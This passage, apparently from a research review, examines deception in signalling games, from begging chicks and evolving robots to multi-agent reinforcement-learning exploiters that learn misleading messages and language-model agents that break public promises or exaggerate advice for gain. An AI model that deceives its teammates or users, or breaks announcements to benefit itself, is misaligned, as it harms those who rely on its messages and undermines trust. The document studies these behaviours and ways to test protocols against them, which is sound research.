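Which role won depended on the ratio between the two roles' stakes, where a role's stake is the difference between its payoffs for winning and losing. In large populations, the role with less at stake almost always won. Because the chance of copying is proportional to the payoff difference, the role with more at stake copies more often and changes faster, so it is likely to lose one of its two strategies first. The slower role still has both, and the one that beats the faster role's remaining strategy then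 takes over.

In one run where senders had twice as much at stake as receivers, liars died out first. Believers then took over because every report was true. In another run, where receivers had twice as much at stake as senders, believers died out first. Truth-telling then spread, because a true report misleads a receiver that always disbelieves. At equal stakes, neither role had an advantage, and from a symmetrical start each of the four possible outcomes occurred a quarter of the time.

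The starting mixture also mattered in small populations. When only 10% of receivers believed at first and senders changed much faster than receivers, believers unexpectedly took over in most cases. Because believers were scarce at first, truth-telling had such a large advantage that lying quickly disappeared, and receivers then did better by believing. This effect faded as populations grew, because larger populations had time to move around the orbit before losing a strategy.

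Vieira and Fontanari conclude that high-stakes deception can be counterproductive and that subtle, low-risk manipulation may have more lasting influence. This goes beyond what their model shows, because stakes matter in it only by setting how fast each side changes. Slowing one side's learning rate should have the same effect as a smaller stake. The victory also lasts only while the losing side has no new strategies. A single mutant liar in a population of truth-tellers facing believers would restart the cycle.

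For artificial agents, this means the size of the rewards can affect stability even when it doesn't change the equilibrium. In the equations for the begging example, the coefficient is 0.12 for parents and 0.0525 for children, so parents tend to change faster. Multiplying every parent's payoff by ten would leave the balance at 25% and 60% but make parents react ten times as fast. It is unclear whether the slower side would also win in this example, because parents' and children's interests partly align and their balance point is not symmetrical.

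### A learning sender and a receiver that keeps up

Learners can also fail to settle even when they keep all their strategies. In the study by Calvano and colleagues mentioned in section 2, the sender learns by trial and error in a version of Crawford and Sobel's game with 21 states, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. It keeps an estimate of what each message earns in each state, usually sends the message with the highest estimate, and updates that estimate after seeing its payoff. The receiver does not have to learn, because it always knows the sender's current policy, including how often the sender experiments. It responds with the average of the states in which the sender uses the message it received.

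The states are 0.05 apart. If each has its own message, an honest sender misses its target by the full bias, while a sender that uses the message for the next state up misses by the difference between the bias and 0.05. Exaggerating by one step therefore brings the sender closer to its target if the bias is more than half the gap, or 0.025. Calvano and colleagues use this threshold in their proof that the sender never settles on an equilibrium. The proof assumes that the sender experiments rarely enough but never stops completely.

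Experimentation breaks the equilibria. In an interval equilibrium, the sender may leave some messages unused, but a sender that experiments will occasionally send one of them, equally often in every state. The receiver therefore learns nothing from the message and responds with 0.5, the average state. A sender with a bias of 0.1 wants that response when the state is 0.4, so it starts sending this message there instead of the one the equilibrium prescribes.

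The sender could instead avoid unused messages by sending several messages interchangeably for the same group of states, but this is also unstable. If one of the messages is slightly more common in the higher states of the group, the receiver answers it with a slightly higher act. The sender then has more reason to use that message in the higher states and less reason to use it in the lower ones, so the difference grows.

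In the simulations, which used biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender's policy kept cycling in a regular pattern. The highest states shared one or more stable messages. In the states below them, the sender kept switching to messages used in higher states. This lowered the acts those messages produced, which gave the sender a reason to switch to higher messages in those higher states too. Eventually the sender stopped using the lowest state's original message, the receiver began to treat it as uninformative, and the sender picked it up again in states near the middle. Calvano and colleagues call this an "escalator".

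Despite this exaggeration, both the sender and the receiver earned more on average, over 1,000 runs at each bias, than they would in the game's best equilibrium. The learning sender repeatedly acts on the incentive to exaggerate that keeps equilibrium messages coarse, but the receiver adjusts at once, so each exaggeration only blurs the distinction between a few nearby states before the code changes. A receiver that relied on an old record of what the messages meant would do much worse.

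How quickly the sender should reduce its experimentation also depends on whether there is a conflict of interest, or bias. A very slow reduction almost always led the sender to reveal every state when there was no bias, but with a bias, slowing the reduction beyond some point lowered the sender's payoff. A developer who is unsure whether the agents' interests conflict therefore can't assume that reducing experimentation more slowly will improve communication.

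These results depend most on the assumption about how fast the receiver adapts. Calvano and colleagues extend their proof to receivers that learn, but only if the receiver's updates eventually become much faster than the sender's. They conjecture that messages would be less informative if the receiver lagged. The sender would be adapting to responses that had already changed and would overcorrect, so the cycles might widen or collapse into babbling, their term for messages that carry no information.

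The begging example gives this conjecture some support, although it is a different game. If parents react to the lie rate of ten time units ago, a delay of less than 3% of a cycle, small swings around the balance point grow by about 70% each cycle. Lying keeps spreading for a while after it has become common enough to drive parents away, and parents keep withdrawing after children have become more honest.

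### When both sides learn

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) tested the same kind of game with two learners and found much more settled behaviour. Their main version has six states, 0.2 apart, with six messages and 11 possible acts. The sender and receiver use the same learning rule and learning rate, and both gradually stop experimenting. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations of up to ten million rounds at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5.

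A run counted as converged once both policies had changed by less than 0.1% over 10,000 consecutive rounds. Every run in the main version met this test, typically within a million rounds, and most reached a Nash equilibrium. The exceptions clustered around two levels of bias, the one above which full honesty is no longer an equilibrium and the one above which babbling is the only equilibrium. Even there, neither side could have gained much by changing its policy; the average possible gain was at most about 0.00085.

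Between biases of 0.1 and 0.3, the agents settled on either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. They settled on the less informative one when the sender was nearly indifferent between the two. Below 0.1, where full honesty is an equilibrium, the agents reached it only when the bias was close to zero. Learners can therefore miss an equilibrium that is best for both sides. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium.

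Reducing experimentation more slowly made these agents more likely to reach an equilibrium and brought the outcome closer to the most informative one. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, however, it eventually harmed the biased sender. The games are nearly the same, so the difference must come from how the agents learn or from the details of the set-up.

One likely cause is that unused messages remain tempting to Calvano and colleagues' sender, which never completely stops experimenting, so an unused message always produces an act near 0.5. Condorelli and Furlan's agents experiment less and less. When Condorelli and Furlan supplied more messages than the sender needed, the sender learned to avoid the extra ones, and the receiver's responses gave it no reason to return to them. This arrangement persists once the agents stop experimenting.

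The spacing of the states matters as well. A bias of 0.1 is two steps in a game with 21 states but half a step in a game with six, so the same bias creates a much stronger temptation to exaggerate in the 21-state game. Spacing cannot be the whole explanation, because Condorelli and Furlan's agents also settled at a bias of 0.2, which is a full step in their game. Neither study changed one of these features while holding the others constant, so how much each contributes is still unknown.

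Even when both sides learn, the receiver sometimes earns less than it would by ignoring the messages, while the sender earns more. This happened in a variation where low states were more common than high ones. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation, but suspect that the receiver may have had several equally good responses to choose from. Convergence therefore does not prove that receivers have protected themselves.

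### Speed and the ability to keep changing

In the coin-toss game, the side that changes faster loses, but in Calvano and colleagues' game, the receiver changes instantly and does better than in any equilibrium. The results differ because imitators that switch quickly to the best current strategy can lose the alternatives, and then they have no reply when the other side changes. Calvano and colleagues' receiver can always reply because it works out a new response to every change in the sender's policy.

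Fast adaptation is thus a weakness only when it ends in a fixed strategy. A side that still learns can exploit the side that stops changing first, even if the fixed strategy was ideal when it was adopted. Parents that all respond to begging are right to do so while every child is honest, but they become easy to exploit as soon as one child is dishonest. Freezing a receiver's network after training creates the same opportunity, which is tested directly in section 6.

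The degree of conflict also matters. In the coin-toss game, one side's success is always the other's failure, so neither gains from a better-informed receiver. In Crawford and Sobel's game, both sides lose when the receiver knows too little, so a changing code can serve both. The begging game lies in between, but parents gain nothing from the signals at its balance point, so they have little to lose by abandoning them.

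### What to vary in a stability test

A single run from a single starting point cannot distinguish a convention that settles from one that cycles slowly or has merely lost its alternatives. The results above suggest varying the following:

| Quantity | Values to compare | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starting mixture | Near the balance point, almost fully honest, almost fully unresponsive | The size of a closed orbit depends on where it starts, and wide orbits come close to losing a strategy |
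| Number of agents | Several successive doublings | If the time to collapse only doubles with each one, nothing is pulling the population back |
| Experimentation | Fading to zero, or continuing at a low level | Continued experimentation can restore lost strategies, but it can also break an equilibrium |
| Rate at which experimentation fades | Fast to very slow | Slower fading helped when both sides learned but eventually hurt a biased sender facing an ideal receiver |
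| Relative learning speed | Sender slower, equal and faster | The side that settles first may be open to exploitation |
| Receiver's delay | None, then increasing | Delay can turn steady cycles into growing ones |
| Conflict of interest | Biases below and above half the gap between states | The temptation to exaggerate depends on the bias relative to the gap |

Agents with equal learning rates may still learn at different speeds. In Condorelli and Furlan's main version, the sender has 36 combinations of state and message to evaluate, and the receiver has 66 combinations of message and act, so each of the receiver's estimates gets fewer updates on average. Larger rewards can also speed up one side, as in the coin-toss game. The safest approach is to measure speed directly, by changing one side's behaviour and timing the other's response.

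Each run should last for several cycles, or long enough to rule cycles out. Learning is slowest near a balance point, where neither side has much to gain. At a response rate of 65%, a healthy child in the begging example gains only about 0.005 by begging. *Maynard Smith revisited* shows how such small differences can affect a short run. When giving was clearly better for the receiver than keeping the resource, the receiver learned always to give in about 95% of runs. When the advantage was smaller, it did so in only 48% of runs and alternated between giving and keeping in another 38.5%. A longer period of experimentation might have removed some of the alternation.

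The analyst should record the lie rate and the response rate throughout each run and plot one against the other. Paths that spiral inwards from several starting points indicate a convention that settles. A path that returns to its starting point, forming a loop whose size depends on that point, indicates a closed orbit. A path that spirals outwards is moving towards the loss of a strategy. In games with many states, the sender's policy can cycle while its overall informativeness barely changes, so the analyst should also track which message the sender uses in each state.

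A population that has stopped changing needs one more check, because it may be at an equilibrium or may just have no other strategies left to copy. The analyst can add a few agents that use a missing strategy, such as liars in an honest population or sceptics in a trusting one. If the newcomers do worse than the rest and disappear, the convention can resist that strategy. If they spread, the population had stopped changing only because no agent was using that strategy. In the begging population where every child begs and every parent responds, a single sceptical parent would earn 0.09 more per encounter than the other parents, and the cycle would start again.

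## Testing a learned protocol with a self-interested agent

Adding liars to an honest population is a good test if the analyst already knows what a lie looks like. When neural networks have learned a protocol, though, a message may be a list of numbers with no obvious meaning. The analyst can instead add an agent with selfish rewards and let it learn what to send. The test has four steps:

1. Train a team whose members all aim for the highest total reward, and confirm that their messages help them.
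2. Replace one member with an agent that maximises only its own reward, and let it learn while the rest of the team stays fixed.
3. Compare everyone's rewards when the newcomer can send messages and when it can't.
4. Let the team start learning again with the newcomer still present.

The third step is needed because a selfish member can hurt the team without sending anything, for instance by taking resources that others were about to collect. The silent newcomer should also train without a channel, because an agent that had learned to rely on false messages would do unusually badly if it suddenly lost its channel, and this would make the messages look more valuable than they are.

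### Checking the cooperative team

A high team score in the first step does not prove that the agents are communicating. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, evolved pairs of simulated robots that had to find a feeding zone they could detect only by driving over it. Each robot could emit a one-bit signal, and its partner could tell where the signal came from. When the robots also had a compass pointing to the food, they stopped using the signal. Without the compass, three runs reached similar scores in different ways. One pair signalled about food, one used the signal as a permanent beacon, and one did not use it. That last pair had no signalling convention to exploit, so the analyst should switch off the team's messages before going further and check that its score falls.

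Agents can also succeed without agreeing on what their messages mean. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), pairs of agents learned to coordinate, but on average they interpreted the signals differently about half the time. In 40% of the experiments, the receiver almost never did what the sender intended, although both earned high rewards. If an analyst judged a message's honesty by what the sender would do on receiving it, many harmless messages in such a pair would look false.

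### One exploiter in a trained team

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) ran an early version of the full test in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents move around a grid and see only the area near them. Each agent's network turns this view into a list of numbers, which the agent sends to every other agent within range. The receivers combine the lists they get and pass on the result, so a message can affect agents several links away.

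The whole channel is differentiable, which means that the training procedure can calculate how a small change in a message would alter the receivers' actions. The exploiter learns by following this gradient:

gⁿ = E[ Σⱼ ∇ log πʲ(aʲ | z) Aⁿ(s) ]

Here πʲ(aʲ | z) is the probability that agent j takes action aʲ, given what the agents observe, and Aⁿ(s) is the exploiter's advantage, or how much better it does than expected. The gradient ∇ is taken only with respect to the exploiter's parameters. If a teammate's action turns out well for the exploiter, the exploiter's network shifts towards messages that make that action more likely. Cooperative training uses the same kind of sum, but it includes every agent's advantage and adjusts the policy the whole team shares.

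Blumenkamp and Prorok used three tasks. In the first, six agents explore a 24 × 24 grid in which obstacles fill 40% of the cells, and an agent earns 1 for entering a cell that no agent has visited. In the second, a wall with a single gap divides the grid, and six agents that start on the left earn rewards only for new cells on the right. In the third, path planning, sixteen agents on a 12 × 12 grid each have their own goal and earn 1 for every time step they spend there, up to 50. Two agents can't occupy the same cell, so they have to avoid one another.

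The table gives the average reward per agent over 100 test episodes, with the standard deviation:

| Task | Agents | Team only, with messages | Team only, no messages | Exploiter sends messages | Exploiter silent | After the team re-adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Team | 67.1 ± 2.8 | 63.2 ± 5.9 | 45.6 ± 5.2 | 58.6 ± 2.3 | 60.8 ± 2.7 |
| | Exploiter | – | – | 103.7 ± 21.1 | 45.5 ± 10.0 | 32.9 ± 13.3 |
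| Split coverage | Team | 52.9 ± 0.5 | 38.9 ± 11.0 | 34.8 ± 3.0 | 47.5 ± 1.9 | 50.8 ± 1.4 |
| | Exploiter | – | – | 90.9 ± 15.0 | 27.6 ± 9.4 | 10.4 ± 6.8 |
| Path planning | Team | 29.1 ± 6.0 | 22.4 ± 6.6 | 8.9 ± 4.3 | 28.0 ± 6.6 | 27.1 ± 5.0 |
| | Exploiter | – | – | 37.7 ± 10.1 | 17.8 ± 19.8 | 5.6 ± 13.8 |

In the first coverage task, sending messages more than doubled the exploiter's reward, from 45.5 to 103.7. Each teammate's reward fell from 67.1 to 45.6. A silent exploiter reduced it by 8.5 points, so the messages accounted for the other 13.0. In path planning, almost all of the teammates' loss came from the messages, since a silent exploiter reduced each teammate's reward by only 1.1.

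The exploiter's gain roughly matched its teammates' loss in the coverage tasks, but in path planning the loss was much larger. In the first coverage task, the exploiter's messages raised its reward by 58.2 and lowered its five teammates' combined reward by 65.0. In split coverage, the gain was 63.3 and the loss 63.5. Each cell gives a reward only once, so the exploiter can collect the cells its teammates avoid. In path planning, the exploiter gained 19.9 while its 15 teammates lost about 287 in total, more than 14 points for every point it gained. It gained nothing from its teammates' goals and needed only a clear route to its own. Its messages probably sent the others on detours, or left them waiting, for much of the episode.

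The exploiter's messages could also reduce the other members' reward by more than communication had raised it. In the first coverage task, communication raised each member's reward by only 3.9, from 63.2 to 67.1, but the exploiter's messages then reduced it by 13.0. The receivers had learned in training to respond to messages but had never encountered false ones.

The share of exploiters is therefore a poor guide to the damage. If one scout in 16 always sent m₀ in the ore game and the others were honest, the lie rate would be 6% and m₀ would be 94% reliable. Even a hauler that needed 80% reliability should keep responding. In path planning, however, team members earned 8.9 with one exploiter among 16 agents, less than the 22.4 earned by teams with no channel. The ore game has only one kind of false message, which misleads a single hauler each time it is sent. Blumenkamp and Prorok's exploiter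 could adjust every number in its message to have the greatest effect, and the result spread from agent to agent.

### What re-adaptation changed

When the team resumed learning, it recovered 71% of its loss in the first coverage task and about 90% in the other two. The exploiter ended up with less than a silent exploiter had earned against the original team. Blumenkamp and Prorok conclude that adaptation neutralizes adversarial communication. Their tests support this for the team, since the exploiter's messages no longer reduced the team's reward once it had re-adapted.

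In two of the tasks, the honest members probably recovered by learning to discount the exploiter's messages while still using one another's, rather than by ignoring all messages. After re-adapting, they earned 50.8 in split coverage and 27.1 in path planning, compared with 38.9 and 22.4 for teams that had never had a channel. This explanation is uncertain because rewards varied so much between episodes. The first coverage task can't show which way the team recovered because communication helped so little there to begin with.

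The exploiter's low final reward is harder to interpret because the team may have learned to compete better for cells or to stop giving way, as well as to ignore false messages. Comparing the exploiter's reward with that of a silent exploiter facing the same re-adapted team would give a fair estimate of how much the messages still helped.

### Reading the exploiter's messages

The rewards show that the messages influenced the team, but not that they were false. To find out what the messages conveyed, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained an interpreter, a separate network that takes a message and reconstructs what the sender saw. They trained it on 50,000 samples from the cooperative agents, so it learned the code as honest senders used it. They then applied it to the exploiter's messages.

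In the coverage tasks, the interpreter turned each message into a map of the cells its sender had visited. The cooperative agents' maps matched their real movements, but the exploiter's did not. In path planning, the exploiter's messages gave a false location for its goal. Across the test samples in all three tasks, the interpreter's reconstructions were much less accurate for the exploiter than for its teammates.

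The interpreter's accuracy may be low because the exploiter uses the team's code to describe things that aren't there, or because it sends patterns outside the code, which the interpreter can't read properly. Blumenkamp and Prorok partly resolved this by training another interpreter on the receivers' side of the channel, where each agent has combined the incoming messages into an estimate of what the whole team has covered. In their examples, these estimates became wrong when the exploiter sent messages. The exploiter's messages therefore made the receivers less accurate and increased its own reward, which is close to what Fallis and Lewis require for deception. That test doesn't depend on whether the messages were false statements in the team's code or patterns outside it that misled the receivers.

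### Removing the competition

The exploiter's training never rewards it for harming anyone. Blumenkamp and Prorok wanted to check that it misled the team only because it was competing with them, so they put the exploiter alone in one half of a divided grid and the team in the other. The exploiter and the team could still exchange messages across the wall, but they could no longer take each other's cells.

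The exploiter learned to cover its own half, and the team's reward stayed level throughout its training. Switching the exploiter's messages on or off made no difference to either side, but it did when the exploiter shared a half with the team. This supports the prediction from signalling theory that false messages depend on a conflict of interest. It doesn't show that the isolated exploiter was honest, because an agent with nothing to gain from the team's behaviour has no reason to send true messages either.

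### What the design leaves open

With one exploiter per team, the experiment measures how much damage a first exploiter can do, but not how much deception the convention can survive. Reaching the 25% lie rate of the begging example would take at least four exploiters among 16 agents. Those exploiters would also mislead one another, and competition might reduce what each one gained.

The two sides also learned in turn. The exploiter trained against a team that could not adapt, and the team then re-adapted to an exploiter that had stopped learning. In each phase, the side that was still learning gained the advantage, as expected from section 5. If the exploiter had resumed training, it might have found another false message that worked, and the cycle might have repeated. Blumenkamp and Prorok list simultaneous training, the study of equilibria and other proportions of exploiters as future work.

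The results may not carry over to other systems, for two further reasons. The exploiter learned from gradients that passed through its teammates' networks, an advantage an outsider would not normally have. The standard deviations in the table describe variation between test episodes, not between training runs. Separate runs can produce different protocols, and some may be harder to exploit than others.

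Later work has mostly extended the test to sabotage and defence. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) still had only one non-cooperative agent in a team of six. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021), Xue, Rabinovich and colleagues trained a model to generate the most damaging messages possible and found many leading methods of learned communication vulnerable. The strongest attacker in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) likewise learned to minimise its victim's reward.

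A saboteur of this kind is useful for measuring the worst case, but it gains from any loss it can cause. A self-interested sender has no reason to lie when its interests match the receivers', so tests with saboteurs can't show how often such senders would lie or whether a partly honest convention would survive them.

### Robots that learned to hide food

In a series of experiments in Lausanne, every robot was both a sender and a receiver, so the two roles evolved together. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, placed groups of ten simulated robots in an arena three metres square. A food source and a poison source both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only when it was very close to one. Each unit of time near food gained it a point, and each unit near poison lost it one. Robots could also emit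 blue light, which others could see from across the arena.

Emitting light did not lower a robot's score, but attracting others to the food could, because only eight robots fitted around it and latecomers sometimes pushed others away. A robot's genes set the connections in a small neural network that controlled both its movement and its light. Each population contained 100 groups and evolved for 500 generations. The genes of the most successful robots or groups passed, with mutation, to the next generation.

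Floreano and colleagues varied how much the robots' interests overlapped. Groups consisted of either identical or unrelated robots, and selection favoured either successful individuals or successful groups. Useful communication evolved in three of the four combinations. With identical robots and group selection, 12 of 20 populations came to signal near food and the other eight near poison. The food signal worked better, but no population in this treatment switched to it during the last 200 generations, because changing either the signal or the response alone would have broken the existing convention.

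The exception was unrelated robots under individual selection. These robots tended to emit light away from the food, and they scored lower than robots whose lights the researchers had disabled. Surprisingly, robots in 17 of the 20 populations were still attracted to blue light.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) investigated why in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They first made unrelated robots emit light at random half the time, wherever they were. As the robots became better at finding food and staying there, more of the lights were near food. This made light a useful clue to where food was, even though no robot had evolved to signal, and from the tenth generation on the robots were significantly attracted to it.

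Mitri and colleagues measured how well the blue light predicted where the food was. They divided each robot's field of view into quarters, ranked the quarters by the amount of blue light, and recorded how often the food lay in each rank. Their index runs from 0, when the light doesn't help predict the food's location, to 1, when it predicts the location perfectly. For example, the index would be 0.12 if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

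Once light emission could evolve, the index rose to 0.12 by generation 16. Robots that lit up near food then attracted other robots, which put them at a disadvantage. Selection reduced emission everywhere, most of all near food, and the index fell sharply until about generation 46. It never reached zero, and the robots' attraction to blue light weakened but persisted.

### Why some information remained

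Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. When light reliably indicates food, other robots follow it closely, and lighting up near food greatly harms the robot that does it. As robots conceal the food more, light becomes a less reliable sign of it and others respond to it less. Lighting up near food then does less harm, so selection against it weakens. Eventually, mutation produces robots that light up near food about as fast as selection removes them.

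Selection against emitting light near food tended to be stronger when robots responded more to the light, but the link was weak. The average correlation was 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 populations. Halfway through a second experiment, Mitri and colleagues cut the rates of mutation and recombination a hundredfold. Emission near food fell from 12% to 8% of the time, but the light remained just as informative because robots with fewer mutations foraged better and more of them gathered at the food.

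That crowding also explains how light can indicate where food is even though robots are least likely to emit it there. Suppose eight robots are at the food, each emitting light 13% of the time, and two are elsewhere, each emitting light half the time. On average, there is about one light at the food and one elsewhere. But the food area is only 2.4% of the arena, so light is far more concentrated there.

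The final populations were very mixed. Over the last ten generations of all 20 populations, the behaviour of 200,000 robots broke down as follows:

| Behaviour | Share of robots |
|---|---|
| Never emitted light near food | 61.5% |
| Emitted light near food up to half the time | 27.3% |
| Emitted light near food more than half the time | 11.2% |
| Avoided blue light | 32.6% |
| Had no attraction to blue light, or up to twice the average | 31.3% |
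| Were attracted at more than twice the average | 36.1% |

Much of the variety may persist because it hardly affects a robot's score, not because the payoffs maintain it, even though the result looks like a hybrid equilibrium. In her doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, Mitri (2009) compared the robots' scores with how they responded to light. The scores of 97.7% of robots did not differ significantly from the best average score. The other 2.3% were very strongly attracted to or repelled by the light and scored close to zero. According to Mitri, these few robots explain why, in the earlier study, robots with lights did worse on average than robots without them.

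*Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010), a follow-up study, varied relatedness in five steps within groups of eight robots. Signals became more reliable as relatedness increased, with a correlation of 0.58 across 150 populations. Relatedness plays the same role as k in the begging game. Unrelated robots scored lower than robots that could not see blue light, so a habit of responding to signals can persist even when the population would be better off without it.

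The robots also show that the lie rate can miss exploitation. A robot that goes dark at the food has sent nothing false. In the ore game, suppose that scouts never sent m₀ from an empty site but sent it from only a quarter of the sites with ore. The lie rate would be zero and m₀ would be 100% reliable, but the messages would carry only 0.14 bits. A test should therefore also record how often senders fail to send a signal that would be true.

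### Forgers and selective receivers

The robots could change when they lit up but not what the light looked like. In *Visual Theory of Mind Enables the Invention of Proto-Writing*, Spiegel, Gelfond and Konidaris (2025) let senders shape the signal itself. Five agents first learned to recognize handwritten digits and take the action that matched each one. They then also began to see images that other agents had drawn with two curved strokes. Receivers used the same network for both kinds of image and had no separate way to tell them apart.

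In the manipulative version of the game, a sender earned a reward for tricking a receiver into acting, and the receiver lost reward if it did. The senders' first drawings looked random. As receivers became choosier about which images they acted on, the drawings turned into convincing copies of real digits. Senders earned more when receivers were confident, which pushed the senders towards drawing typical digits rather than borderline ones.

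Receivers could not protect themselves by ignoring every signal, because they would have lost the rewards for responding to real digits. Birds face the same problem when they meet both toxic butterflies and edible mimics. The true signals came from the environment, so forgeries could not stop them. In a learned protocol, however, honest senders can also stop using a signal that receivers no longer trust.

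How well a sender can forge signals depends on its tools. Two strokes are enough to imitate a digit, but when Spiegel and colleagues switched to photographs of objects such as palm trees and rockets, senders limited to a few strokes had difficulty fooling receivers. Learned protocols usually lack this protection, since an exploiter often has the same output channel as the honest agents and can reproduce their messages exactly.

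In another version, the agents began to cooperate after 300 rounds of training in manipulation. Their drawings gradually became abstract symbols that no longer looked like digits, but receivers still understood them. A signal that began as a forgery can therefore become an honest convention if the rewards change. However, the manipulation results mainly concern how the drawings looked, and don't establish how often receivers were fooled at each stage or whether that rate settled.

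### What each side could change

The experiments differ most in how much freedom they gave to senders and receivers:

| Experiment | What senders could change | What receivers could change | Who learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenkamp and Prorok, exploitation | One exploiter's messages and movements | Nothing | The exploiter |
| Blumenkamp and Prorok, re-adaptation | The honest agents' messages | Their responses and movements | The team |
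| Mitri and colleagues, evolving light | When each robot emitted light | How each robot moved in response | All robots at once |
| Spiegel and colleagues, manipulation | The form of each drawing | Which images to act on | All agents at once |

Exploitation was most profitable when receivers could not change. When both sides adapted together, the robots' signals lost most of their information and receivers responded only weakly, while the digit forgers had to keep improving. This pattern fits the theory, but the experiments also differ in their tasks, learning methods and conflicts of interest, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the receivers' ability to adapt.

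None of these experiments compared both the lie rate and the response rate with a known prediction. A more direct comparison would keep one task and vary only which agents learn. The modified ore game from section 4 would suit this well because its equilibrium is known to have a lie rate of 25% and a response rate of 60%. Networks could first learn an honest convention with shared rewards. The scouts would then switch to their own rewards, one at a time in some runs and all together in others, while the haulers' networks stayed frozen, learned at intervals or learned continuously. If haulers that learned continuously brought both rates close to the predicted values, this would be evidence that the hybrid equilibrium describes both learned protocols and begging chicks.

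## Checking whether the models fit language-model agents

Large language models learn from human text, so they start with words people already use, whereas the networks in section 6 started with meaningless signals. Several experiments from 2026 had these models play games and measured how often their messages were false. Most of the experiments tested only whether a model would mislead. Testing whether a convention survives exploitation also requires receivers that can detect false messages and respond differently afterwards.

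### Inherited and learned meaning

Freeborn points out that the receiver in a standard signalling game has to learn what the signals mean from rewards. A hauler that receives its first m₀ therefore has no reason to travel. A language model can act on the message "there is ore at this site" immediately, because it has already learned what those words mean from its training text.

The first message can therefore be a lie. Sobel's definition of lying, described in section 3, requires an accepted meaning, which English has, unlike a learned protocol. An exploiter also doesn't have to wait for honest senders to make the signal reliable, because receivers may already trust the words.

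That initial trust can come from training or from the prompt, the text that sets up the task, and has little to do with how honest the other agents in the game are. Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, told their agents to interpret other players' statements cautiously, which gave them a reason for suspicion before anyone had lied. In *Four Bridges* (2026), an informed agent could warn three others about a "death room", and some of them voiced scepticism even when the warning was honest. At least one uninformed agent entered the room in 94% of all runs.

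Training may also discourage lying regardless of the payoffs. In the terms of section 4, a reluctance to lie is like a penalty that applies only to liars, so a strong enough reluctance could keep every sender honest. But an analyst can't tell how strong it is from the payoff table, and rewording the prompt may change it.

Some of the theory applies unchanged to language-model agents. A receiver still has a break-even reliability, and a sender still gains from a lie only if someone acts on it. The replicator dynamics are harder to apply, because in most of these experiments the models' weights (the numerical settings that training produces) stay fixed, and nothing makes a successful strategy more common in the next run.

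An agent can still adapt within a conversation if its prompt includes a record of earlier rounds. That adaptation disappears when the conversation ends, whereas a convention formed through repeated learning would carry over to new partners. Ten rounds of play are enough to observe how agents react to being misled, but not to determine whether a partly honest convention would survive.

### Advice and promises in a single round

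The benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, mentioned in section 2, tests advisers whose preferences differ from the user's. Eight models played the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game, producing 39,569 messages at five levels of bias. The benchmark measures the mutual information between the state and the receiver's act as a share of its maximum. At a bias of 0.12, the largest tested, the models averaged 0.82, compared with 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. The average excludes one model that too often failed to follow the required format.

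The models nearly always sent the state plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers they sent were within 0.002 of that sum. With a state of 0.30 and a bias of 0.12, the sender reports 0.42. A receiver that takes the number literally chooses 0.42, the sender's preferred choice, while one that corrects for the bias subtracts 0.12 and chooses 0.30. The benchmark included only the second kind of receiver, a statistical procedure fitted to the logged messages, so the senders gained nothing by exaggerating.

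It is unclear whether 0.42 is a lie, because inherited meaning doesn't determine whether a bare number is a report of the state or a recommendation. It is false as a report, but as a recommendation it accurately conveys what the sender wants.

Being vague would not have helped the sender either. Against this receiver, a sender with a bias of 0.12 loses about 0.014 on average if it reveals everything and 0.050 if it uses the equilibrium's two intervals. Some models could work out the intervals. When the prompt gave the right number of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias. But this hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. The benchmark therefore cannot show what these models would do if being vague reduced their loss. It also cannot show a loss of trust, because the receiver had already corrected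 for the exaggeration and there were no later rounds.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, studied broken promises with nine models, six games and groups of three to five players. One of the games was the Diner's Dilemma, in which diners split the bill equally. With five diners, the payoffs are as follows:

| Orders | Payoff from the cheap dish | Payoff from the expensive dish |
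|---|---|---|
| All cheap | 3.0 | – |
| One expensive, four cheap | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| One cheap, four expensive | −1.8 | 3.2 |
| All expensive | – | 2.0 |

Whatever the others order, the expensive dish earns a diner 3.8 more. Everyone is nevertheless better off if all five order the cheap one.

The researchers showed each model its own public announcement and those of the other players, then asked for its actual choice. They sampled each choice five times and took the most common answer. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29% for the smaller of two Qwen models to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. They did so 72.9% of the time when it could benefit them without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when it could benefit them only by hurting the group.

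These figures measure willingness to deviate and probably overstate willingness to deceive. The researchers had assigned the announcements, so no model chose to make a false promise. The other players existed only as a description in the prompt, so nobody received the announcement, and there was no later round in which anyone could become less trusting.

### Repeated play with a memory of past lies

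A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let agents choose their own announcements and play for ten rounds. It used GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five, with 20 runs for each of 126 combinations of game and group. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. It also rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5 and saw those ratings in the next round, so receivers could adapt.

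When all five agents ran the same model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude kept every announcement in the Weakest Link game, where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward. It broke 61.9% of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where each player would rather someone else volunteered. This fits the prediction that common interest supports honesty. In the conditions with the most deception, the agents' private plans already included more than 90% of the breaks, so most were not last-minute changes of mind.

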